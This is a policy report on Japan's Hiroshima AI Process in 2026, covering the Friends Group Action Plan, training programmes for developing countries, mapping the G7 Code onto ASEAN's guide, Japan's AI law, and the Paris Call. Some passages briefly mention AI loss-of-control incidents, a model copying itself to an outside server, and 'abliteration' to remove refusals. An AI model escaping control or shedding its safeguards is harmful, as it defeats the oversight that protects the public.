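The case for such a list is that it spreads good practice at almost no cost. For an official in a small country writing rules for AI purchasing, it does not matter whether KDDI built its security portal before or after the Tokyo meeting. Finished material is also more dependable than a promise, since the official can read it today. And a group without a budget or legal powers has few other ways to get companies involved. If the ministry had accepted only new projects, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic might have stayed out of the annex.

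Supporters of the Hiroshima AI Process also hope that common material will bring national policies closer together. *Diverging paths to AI governance* (Callegari and Alaamer, 2025), written by two staff members of the World Economic Forum, itself a partner, argues that the process could offer common ground to countries with very different approaches. It also warns that models of AI governance developed outside the Global South could end up steering the region's technology. A shared collection of methods might help countries find common ground, but it could also add to this outside influence, because the company material in this annex comes entirely from American and Japanese firms.

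However, the annex is a poor catalogue. Only Autodesk and KDDI link to their material, and there is no index by subject or type of user, so the official with the purchasing rules would still have to do most of the searching. Some of the text reads like advertising. Autodesk calls itself the world's leading publisher of original AI research on computer-aided design geometry, and CAIDP mentions its newsletter's 77,000 subscribers.

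One objection to the list is that it shows no added effort. A company can appear in an intergovernmental action plan for work it did years ago for its own reasons, and the organisers can present 20 entries as the outcome of a two-day meeting. This objection applies even to some of the new projects. The APO signed its cooperation agreement with the United Nations University on 11 March, five days before the plan came out, according to the Asian Productivity Organization's *APO and United Nations University Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Its summit might well have been planned without the Friends Group. CAIDP's page is a much smaller project, but it exists because of the Hiroshima AI Process.

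The objection is convincing against the name "Action Plan" but less so against the list itself. Bogen and colleagues had advised companies to separate current practices from plans in their reports to the OECD, and doing the same would have improved this document. One list could have held existing material, with links, and the other new projects, each with a date and a contact person. The second list would have been short, with perhaps nine entries from the annex, and less impressive to present at a closing ceremony, but it would have made the missing summit and workshop much easier to follow up. The ministry can still follow up with little effort before the term ends in March 2027, by asking each of the 26 leaders what it did and publishing the replies.

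## Programmes for countries outside the G7

Few Friends Group members have a developer of the most advanced AI, so most have little use for the Code of Conduct at home. The Action Plan 2026 offers these countries training for officials and students, and help making different sets of AI rules compatible. By early December 2026, Japan and its partners had held some of the training and a workshop in Bangkok, but there was no public record of a course at the main new programme, an academy run with the World Bank.

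### The AI Academy

The World Bank announced the AI Academy on the first day of the Tokyo meeting. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said the academy was meant to support "countries of the Global South and others". In its Action Plan the next day, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group offered the courses only to its own members and apparently planned to hold them in Japan. The Action Plan's wording excludes officials from Brazil, which is only an observer, and from most African countries, since the group's only known African members are Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal.

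The plan lists staff skills, infrastructure, "small AI" and applications in local languages as subjects, but no syllabus seems to have been published. "Small AI" is the World Bank's name for practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve a specific local problem. One example would be a program that identifies a crop disease from a photo on a cheap phone. According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), 2.2 billion people are offline, and low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use.

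Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argued in August that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. They can adapt small tools to local needs in medicine, schools, courts and farming, he said in the bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

This advice is sensible for a country with little computing power but has little to do with the Code. An official who learns how to buy a crop-disease program will rarely need to know how a developer protects its model weights. The Academy would therefore do more to spread the use of AI than to spread the Hiroshima rules.

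Neither the bank nor the ministry seems to have named a funder or published dates, participant numbers or a budget. They have until March 2027, when the plan's term ends.

An earlier event gives some idea of the new academy's likely size. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the World Bank ran a "Digital Academy" in Tokyo from 2 to 6 December 2024, under a cooperation agreement they had signed in 2023. About 70 people from 21 countries registered, including officials and company employees from Asia, the Pacific, the Caucasus and Eastern Europe. They attended roundtables, visited technical sites and gave presentations, according to the ministry's *Results of the Digital Academy in Collaboration with the World Bank* (2024). The Japanese government and the Digital Development Partnership, a multi-donor World Bank fund, supported the event (World Bank, 2024). They may well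 pay for the new academy too, but nobody has confirmed it. A course of the same size would have room for about one person from each of the 66 members.

In February 2026 Gill called for a "very close partnership" with Japan on transferring knowledge, noting that the country was the World Bank's second-largest shareholder, according to Jiji Press' *World Bank Economist Seeks Cooperation from Japan on AI* (2026). *Scaling Digital Impact Through Global AI and Digital Knowledge Center* (Choi, 2026) describes a similar arrangement with South Korea, in which a World Bank centre uses Korean institutions and experts to turn the country's digital experience into projects elsewhere.

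African public officials already have an alternative in the free AI training that the African Development Bank, UNDP's AI Hub, Google and the learning platform Apolitical launched across the continent in September 2026 (allAfrica, *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training*, 2026).

### Courses, visits and the numbers behind them

The Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), the government's aid agency, ran an online AI course for developing countries in 2025 and promised in the Action Plan to run a larger one in 2026. The plan gives no 2025 enrolment figure against which to measure any growth.

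JICA also scheduled a course on AI and data policy for 18 to 31 October 2026, with ten days of teaching. According to JICA's *Digital Policy on the Use of AI and Data for Socio-Economic Development* (2026), participants will learn about development through digital technology, with Japan's experience as one example.

The largest targets are for Africa and predate the Action Plan. In August 2025 Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, told a conference in Yokohama on African development that Japan would train 30,000 people in AI for African industry within three years. Japan also wants to set up research hubs across the continent and train 500 core specialists. Split evenly among Africa's 54 countries, this would be about 556 trainees and nine specialists each.

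JICA is working on this with African universities, the University of Tokyo and the Matsuo Institute, which is named after the researcher who gave the expert talk at both Friends Group meetings. Beginners study machine learning and learn how to process large datasets and present results. They practise on business problems such as marketing. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hopes that graduates will found companies or do joint research with local and Japanese firms.

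The Japanese foreign ministry's March tour for AI policy officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries was much smaller. The ministry's *AI Diplomacy* calls it the "AI×Trust Program" and does not give the number of guests or the cost.

Yuko Harayama described the Tokyo centre's project on the GPAI centres' student communities to the OECD's education director in July, according to NICT's *Discussion with Mr. Andreas Schleicher, Director for Education and Skills, OECD* (2026).

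| Programme | For whom | Known scale | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Academy | Friends Group members | no figures found | no public record of a course |
| JICA online course | developing countries | no figures in the plan | held in 2025, larger version planned for 2026 |
| JICA policy course | participants from abroad | ten teaching days | scheduled for October 2026 |
| African AI training | students and workers | 30,000 people in three years | runs until about August 2028 |
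| AI×Trust Program | policy officials | seven countries | held in March 2026 |

On 31 October 2026, the foreign ministers of the Quad (Japan, the United States, Australia and India) announced more than $85 million for access to reliable AI services in the Indo-Pacific. This is the clearest recent funding figure, though it comes from outside the Friends Group. Jiji Press' *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026) gives no separate figure for Japan, and nothing suggests that the money will pay for the Academy.

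### How to map one set of rules onto another

The other kind of help concerns interoperability. A software company in Jakarta with customers abroad may have to read the Code of Conduct, a regional guide and several national guidelines that cover much of the same ground. A mapping tells the company how much of its work for one set of rules also counts towards another. The method has four steps:

1. Split both documents into single demands, and note who should do what and for whom.
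2. Look for a counterpart to each demand anywhere in the other document.
3. Mark each pair as a match, a partial match or a gap.
4. Repeat the search in the other direction, because each document may contain demands that the other lacks.

The example below applies these steps to action 4 of the Code, on sharing information about risks and incidents. The other document is ASEAN's January 2025 guide to generative AI, a supplement to its general AI guide. The supplement's recommendations cover nine subjects, including incident reporting (ASEAN, 2025).

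| Action 4 of the Code | ASEAN guide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should work towards reporting incidents | ASEAN should develop a common understanding of how to define, track, document and report incidents | partial match: same subject, different addressee |
| They should share information with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers | Outside reports can go to regulators, users, customers and others in the supply chain | partial match: the audiences overlap |
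| They should share evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities "as appropriate" | Developers should give the companies that use their models important information about them (under a different subject, development and deployment) | partial match: narrower audience, no mention of dangerous capabilities |
| They should respect intellectual property | Disclosure should protect trade secrets and intellectual property | match |
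| No definition of an incident | ASEAN could refer to the OECD's definition | gap in the Code |
| No scale of severity | Reporting duties could depend on how severe an incident is | gap in the Code |

The two gaps the G7 left are the most useful result. A company that wanted to follow action 4 properly could fill them by using the ASEAN guide, which would give it the OECD's definition and a severity scale.

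The table, unlike a list of shared topics, also shows that ASEAN wrote its recommendations for regional policymakers, while the Code is for developers. A company that reports every incident has followed action 4 of the Code, but it cannot carry out the ASEAN recommendation, which is for ASEAN itself. Such a mapping is therefore probably more useful to officials, who could use it as a checklist when they write the regional company guidelines that ASEAN recommends elsewhere in the guide.

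The two documents are closer on labelling AI-generated content, where both favour watermarks and similar tools. ASEAN adds that people can alter some watermarks or strip identifying data from a file, and that governments will also need enforcement measures.

The G7 and ASEAN probably differ most on the dangers at the top of the G7's list, such as help with biological weapons. ASEAN discusses these under "future consideration", on the grounds that highly advanced models were not yet widespread in the region. This was a weak reason for delay even in 2025, because a model can do harm outside the country where it was developed.

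*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) compares the Code with G7 members' own AI regulations. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the Code "aligns closely with existing policies in all G7 nations". This is to be expected, since those nations wrote it. Close alignment is less assured in Southeast Asia, whose governments had no part in the drafting.

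### The mappings by Singapore and Fayston

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) lead the official mapping of the Code and the ASEAN guide. They are working through ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which IMDA chairs and which drew up the guide, so the project has a good chance of influencing later ASEAN texts. The mapping builds on a January 2026 statement in which ASEAN's digital ministers and Japan agreed to make their systems of AI governance more interoperable. Japan proposed the statement, according to *第5回日ASEANデジタル大臣会合* (2026), MIC's report on the meeting in Hanoi.

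No finished mapping seems to have been published by early December. The two governments had at least one opportunity to discuss it, at their first digital cooperation dialogue on 19 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Singapore's Ministry*, 2026). The agenda included AI, infrastructure, online safety and quantum cryptography.

Fayston Preparatory School set out to compare the OECD's reporting framework with the rules that schools follow, including those for accreditation, in which an outside body certifies a school's quality. Fayston wants to find the overlaps and gaps, and then practical ways for a school to use the framework. It planned a working paper for 2026, which it would share with the Friends Group and the partners.

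The idea makes sense for a school that has already filed a report with the OECD. If an accreditor asks how teachers learn to use AI safely, for example, the school could reuse much of its answer to the OECD's question about staff training. But the OECD replaced its questionnaire ten weeks after Fayston made the pledge. Any matching based on the old 39 questions would need revision, as any mapping does when either side changes.

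### The workshop in Bangkok

Thailand's foreign ministry had promised a second workshop on the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, which helps governments in emerging and developing countries write AI policies based on the OECD's principles. The workshop took place on 30 and 31 March 2026, two weeks after the Action Plan came out, so the organisers must have planned it beforehand.

The toolkit has three parts: a self-assessment for governments, an AI research assistant that searches AI policies from around the world, and fact sheets based on OECD analysis. Participants from Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries tried it out and discussed its future use and AI safety. Some experts from the region presented uses of AI in education and health care. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which participate in the reporting framework, described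 their experience.

An official drafting an AI strategy could use such a toolkit straight away, but the Bangkok participants could make only limited changes to it. The Japanese ministry wrote at the time that the toolkit was "nearing completion", and in June Japan, Costa Rica and Britain presented the first version at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. The first workshop, in August 2025, was early enough to allow larger changes.

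The Thai foreign ministry was supposed to co-host the workshop with the OECD and the British and Japanese foreign ministries. In the Japanese accounts, Thailand appears only as a participant and the location. The workshop took place at the Japanese ambassador's residence, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications names only Britain as a co-host. Japan took much of the credit, though Thai officials may have done more of the work than these accounts suggest.

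### Japan's commercial aim

The Japanese government openly expects something in return for this help. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes on its AI diplomacy page that it works with the Global South on safe AI while "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business". It wants to build AI ecosystems suited to each country's needs, partly with Japanese technology. The aim is strategic as well as commercial, since the ministry opens the page by stating that AI "now directly influences national power".

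In January 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications proposed a one-year digital work plan to the ASEAN ministers, who approved it. The ministry says it drew up the plan to help ASEAN reach its digital goals, with Japanese companies' expansion into foreign markets in mind. The plan included the Friends Group's meeting in Tokyo, as well as cooperation on language models and training. The ministry therefore saw the meeting partly as a way to support exports.

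Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also oversees a public-private fund for telecommunications, broadcasting and postal projects overseas. According to the ministry, the fund had approved about ¥228 billion in investments and loans by the end of March 2026. That is far more than anyone has announced for the Academy, though the comparison is not entirely fair, because the fund expects to recover its investments and mostly supports things other than AI.

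Help with a commercial motive can still be useful. It may even last longer, because a government that expects future customers has a reason to keep running courses when budgets are tight. Other providers have similar interests. Google, for example, helps train African officials who may later buy its services.

The important question for the receiving countries is whether the help ties them to a particular supplier. The OECD toolkit does not tie them to one, and a student in Nairobi who learns machine learning from a Japanese course can use those skills at any company. The visits to Japanese start-ups are closer to sales promotion, but they do not oblige policy officials to buy anything.

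Language models carry a greater risk, but they are what several Southeast Asian countries want most. ASEAN reports in its guide that leading Western models work poorly in Thai and miss much of the culture. Thailand has a public project, ThaiLLM, to train an open-source model on Thai text, partly to reduce "reliance on foreign AI solutions". The Vietnamese company VinAI built the open-source model PhoGPT for similar reasons, and Singapore has developed one for the whole region. A Japanese model would be just as foreign as an American one, so Japan's offer will appeal to these countries only if it helps them build their own.

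In a January statement, Japan agreed with ASEAN to cooperate on technology transfer and on models that respect each country's language, culture and values. That month it also agreed with Cambodia to work on a large language model for Khmer and on training AI specialists. A May agreement with Viet Nam covers language models and AI governance. The Philippines signed a declaration on AI cooperation with Japan on 28 May, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Signing of Joint Declaration of Intent on the Establishment of Cooperation* (2026).

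The Cambodian and Malaysian ministers have spoken in favour of this kind of cooperation. But ministers rarely criticise a donor in public, so their support is weak evidence of what their countries have gained.

Their other partnerships are better evidence that they do not want to depend on Japan. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia all joined the China-led AI organisation in July. IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* also lists the United States, China, the European Union, Microsoft and Google among the group's partners. Governments with this many offers can compare terms, and the terms of the Khmer project matter a great deal. Cambodia will gain a capability of its own if its developers can download the model and retrain it, as Thai developers are meant to do with ThaiLLM, but it will mainly gain a supplier if a Japanese company keeps control. The ministry's summary of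 the agreement does not specify which arrangement the two governments intend.

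## Japan's AI law and its position at the Paris meeting of November 2026

Japan regulates AI at home much as the G7 does through the Code of Conduct, by stating what it expects and relying on companies to cooperate. Parliament passed the main law, the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies (the AI law), in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September that year. Japan's Cabinet Office says the country introduced the law because it had fallen behind in developing and using AI and because many people were worried about the risks.

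### What the AI law requires

Most of the law's 28 articles concern the government, which must promote research, open computing facilities and data to researchers and companies, support training, and write a Basic Plan for AI. A strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, with all the other ministers as members, prepares the plan.

Everyone else has lighter duties:

- Universities and other research bodies should try to carry out AI research, spread the results and train specialists.
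- Companies that develop, supply or use AI should try to use it actively, so as to become more efficient and create new industries. They must also cooperate with the government's measures.
- Members of the public should try to learn about AI and support the measures.

The only firm duty Japan's AI law places on companies is to cooperate. Its provisions for companies begin by encouraging them to use more AI, a starting point few other countries' AI laws share.

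The law deals with risk in three places. Its basic principles call for transparency, because misuse could lead to crime, leaks of personal information or copyright infringement. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. Those norms include the Hiroshima documents, so the Code of Conduct can influence Japanese policy indirectly, although the guidelines, like the Code, are not binding. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can then give companies guidance, advice and information.

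Japan's AI law requires companies to cooperate with officials, but it contains no fine and no power to take a product off the market. If a company sold a chatbot that revealed patients' medical records, and then ignored officials who asked what went wrong, it would breach this duty. Officials could repeat their advice and warn the public. When the bill was before parliament, the government indicated that it could name a company in a serious case, though no article expressly provides for this.

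The company would still face other laws. Japan's privacy regulator can issue binding orders over the leaked records, and patients can sue. The gap is therefore widest for dangers that no older law covers, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks but has not yet harmed anyone. The AI law does not let the government demand access to such a model before release. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches.

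### The Basic Plan and the money

The government completed the first Basic Plan in December 2025. On 19 December Takaichi told the strategy headquarters that it was time to "launch a counteroffensive" in AI together with the private sector. She said the government would invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI-related measures and, from May 2026, give over 100,000 officials access to Gennai, a generative AI tool built by the Digital Agency. Jiji Press did not report how many years the investment would cover.

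A shortage of workers explains much of this enthusiasm. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office notes that Japan outside Tokyo has lost about 15 million people of working age in 30 years, roughly a fifth of the total. Real wages per person rose by about 3% over the same period, against about 50% in the United States. The Cabinet Office also cites an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working time by 17.2% on average, equal to the work of about 12 million people. The 12 million figure is 17.2% of a workforce of almost 70 million, so it treats every saved hour as a replacement for hired labour, even though an hour saved in an Osaka office does not help fill a shift in a rural nursing home.

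The sectors that most need AI have been slow to adopt it. Only 8.9% of medical, care and welfare organisations and 12.4% of logistics and transport organisations had introduced or were using generative AI, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). This low uptake helps explain why Japan wanted "social deployment" on the agenda in Tokyo.

### The 2026 revision

The government published a draft revision in June 2026, only about six months after the first plan. It wrote the draft with the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI and the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as much as it helps the engineers who repair them. The draft called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers,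 and for support for technology that detects AI-generated content.

On 10 July the strategy headquarters approved the draft of this second Basic Plan. The draft then needed only cabinet approval, and there is no clear public confirmation that the cabinet gave it. It probably did, since every minister belongs to the headquarters and had in effect already agreed.

Takaichi spoke mostly about growth that day. She promised public and private investment in "vertical AI", which is built for one industry or task, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. But she also said that the government itself had to be able to evaluate high-performance AI, according to the prime minister's office. To do this, she wanted to review the AI law, which had been fully in force for just over ten months, and strengthen the Japan AI Safety Institute, a public body that works on methods for testing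 AI.

The review has moved slowly since then. On 22 October Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, chaired the first meeting of a new council on AI and digital reform. He set a year-end deadline for three subjects on the spread of AI: what an AI-driven society should look like, principles for reform, and faster deployment. He left "strengthening AI governance" until after New Year, according to the prime minister's office, although he told the responsible minister to keep reviewing the AI law.

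The council's first meeting lasted 30 minutes. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the review was one of five issues before the council, along with how to treat contracts made by AI agents and which tasks only licensed professionals may perform. Four days later, a separate expert panel discussed a working group on amending the law. An amendment before 2027 is therefore very unlikely.

It is also unclear who is in charge. The communications ministry runs the Hiroshima AI Process, the Cabinet Office administers the AI law, and the foreign ministry conducts AI diplomacy. Outside experts on the new council asked the government to clarify who leads on regulation, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026).

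### The G7 statement of October 2026

The G7 was meanwhile turning from AI in general to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October under France's presidency, and all seven countries, the European Union and the OECD took part. France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI. The host issues such a statement in its own name, so it commits the other governments less than the ministers' joint declaration of May.

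The statement covers two groups of risks. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over a model. The second is deliberate misuse, for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological or radiological weapons. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026) describes the statement in detail, based on the communications ministry's provisional translation.

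Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, but did not agree on any particular measure. The statement calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. It recommends building on existing work, including the OECD's reporting framework and the work of international standards bodies and a network of governments that cooperate on measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

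One option in the statement is a new high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to serious, fast-moving incidents. The G7 now has four separate channels that could deal with a frontier AI emergency, one each for digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries. If an AI-aided attack hit banks in several countries at once, all four might need to act. The ministers did not decide to create the group. As Akinai points out, Japan would first have to settle which of its own ministries should be represented.

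Hisayuki Fujii, by then Japan's communications minister, told the meeting that the Hiroshima AI Process had to respond quickly to new risks. He offered cooperation with the G7 and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing, and said Japan would use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values. He also offered to develop AI together with countries of the Global South, which largely repeated what Japan had told its guests in March.

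### Did Japan sign in Paris?

Three weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace, and around 50 participants, including Takaichi, joined by video. According to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said that advanced AI was creating new security problems, including its use in cyberattacks and the loss of control, and that countries had to cooperate because the effects crossed borders. This was a change of emphasis from her message to the Tokyo meeting, in which she had presented safety mainly as a condition for growth.

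The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Two days later, a German-language news site reported that Takaichi had called for more safety but had not signed the declaration (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). The official lists of signatories contradict each other on this point.

| | Canadian government's list | Dutch government's list |
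|---|---|---|
| Published | 9 November | 10 November |
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | the same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | ten, including Sakana AI | nine, without Sakana AI |

The first list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the second from Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report for The Next Web, also lists six countries and leaves out Japan.

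The Dutch list is probably more complete. It appeared about ten hours after the last change to the Canadian page, which carries a notice that the declaration was open to new endorsements and "is being updated". The Canadian text also looks like a slightly older draft, because it does not mention "verification" among the areas where quick results are urgent. The Dutch text does, as does the French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

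Japan most likely was not among the first six signatories and joined within a day, in which case the German report and The Next Web's would be based on the earlier list. But the Dutch page may instead be mistaken. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, disappeared from the list of companies in the same version that added Japan to the countries, so somebody may have confused the two. That would not explain why Britain and Sierra Leone were also added. Jiji's report on Takaichi's remarks does not mention a signature, and a statement from Tokyo would settle whether Japan signed.

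Japan does not seem to have given a reason for not signing, then or later. It may have been concerned about its alliance with the United States, which took part in the meeting through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but did not sign. Or several ministries may still have needed to approve the text. There is no evidence for either explanation.

Japan's signature would add weight to the declaration. Four of the seven G7 countries have signed if Japan and Britain are counted, but only France and Canada have if they are not. Germany, Italy and the United States are on neither list of signatories.

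### What the Paris Call promises

The signatories name the Hiroshima process first among the earlier efforts they want to build on. Their main commitments are a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, clear responsibility for everyone involved, and better sharing of information about incidents.

The table compares the text with the Code of Conduct on three points.

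| | Code of Conduct, 2023 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | developers should use independent outside tests as well as their own | signatories commit to independent evaluation; developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incident alerts | developers should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents | signatories commit to reporting and early warning systems, and will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
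| Deadlines | none | none |

The main advance on testing is that the signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public collection of test methods and results. Readers of the first company reports to the OECD could not compare them because each company described its tests in its own way. A standard format would solve much of that problem, if the signatories agree on one.

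The Paris text also gives public authorities a role they do not have under the Code. The signatories promise, under the supervision of national authorities, "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that those authorities have set or recognised. This wording is much firmer than anything in the Code, but its effect depends on each country's standards. Japan's AI law sets no safety standards for advanced models, so the promise would change little there until the government finishes its review.

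The passage on incidents is more specific than the Code about what to report. It covers serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" (in which people lose control of a system), and other early signs of serious harm. The signatories see value in classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information in a timely manner. They do not define "serious" or "timely", so a developer whose model had copied itself to an outside server could not tell from the text how soon to notify a government.

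Some of the other promises have no clear counterpart among the Code's 11 actions. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. The developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but promise no particular remedy.

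Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The signatories set no shared limit on risk, so they could all meet their commitments without agreeing on any result that would stop a release. The Paris Call is better than the Code on what to publish and how to shut a model down, but about as weak on when action is required.

### The case for staying voluntary

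Japan's approach has kept many countries and companies involved. The Friends Group grew from 66 members in March to 70 by August, and the Partners' Community from 38 to 52 by October, according to Akinai's article. Neither Google, a partner since the community began, nor Meta signed the Paris Call. The United States belongs to the Friends Group and attended the G7 meeting, but would not sign the Paris text. If the United States would not accept a declaration without deadlines or penalties, a binding treaty would have little chance.

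Akinai argues that Japan also benefits when the G7 uses existing work, because Japan can bring in a process it already helps run instead of competing for influence over a new body. Takemi's case for sustained dialogue supports such continuity, since regular contact may keep national rules from diverging further.

*AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a May policy paper from Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party, presents the choice in similar terms. It calls for a shift from debating how strict regulation should be to the "design of trust". The aim is reasonable, since a badly designed strict rule protects nobody, but designing trust still requires deciding how strict to be. People usually trust a medicine or an aircraft because somebody has the power to keep a dangerous one off the market.

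### The case that the rules lag behind

Critics can point out that the government revised its Basic Plan after six months because the models had changed, and called for a review of the AI law less than a year after it took full effect. The reason Takaichi gave, that the state must be able to evaluate powerful AI, implies that it cannot yet do so well enough. In Paris she spoke of a loss of control, a danger her government has guidelines for but no legal powers to address.

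The Friends Group's size also matters less on this question than on others. Most of its 70 members have no company that trains the strongest models, so their support does nothing to make those models safer. Few companies train such models, and several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, accepted the somewhat more demanding Paris text. This suggests Japan could ask more of leading companies without losing all of them.

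Communist members of parliament want Japan to go much further. Akinai notes that they have asked the government to urge all countries to pause or ban the development of the most advanced AI. The G7 is not considering either measure.

The two views can be combined because international and national rules serve different purposes. The Friends Group can stay voluntary and broad while Japan gives its own authorities the power to test powerful models and require reports of serious incidents. Such a law would be consistent with the Hiroshima AI Process, since the G7 expected governments to develop fuller rules. The critics are right that Japan is late, mostly in its domestic review, which has a deadline of the end of 2026 for spreading AI but none for governance.

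### The AI Summit

Japan still has no date for the AI Summit it wants to host. Takaichi set that aim in December 2025 and repeated it in her February message. The main change since then is in the number of governments that support the idea.

France was the first of the two to do so. Macron welcomed Takaichi's plan in their joint statement of spring 2026, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's summary. The two leaders also agreed to promote international governance in line with the Hiroshima AI Process and, according to the statement's full text, to set up a regular dialogue between senior officials. The first round took place in Paris on 19 June, and companies from both countries joined part of it (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

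In July Takaichi told Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, to start coordinating quickly with the countries concerned. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz visited Tokyo on 28 October, and Takaichi announced that the two countries would create their own high-level dialogue on AI and work together towards a summit in Japan, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

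At the Paris meeting in November, Takaichi again spoke of hosting the summit at an early date. She linked it to a "free and open Indo-Pacific", Japan's long-standing policy of keeping the region's trade and sea routes open under common rules. By early December the government had not announced a year, city or theme.
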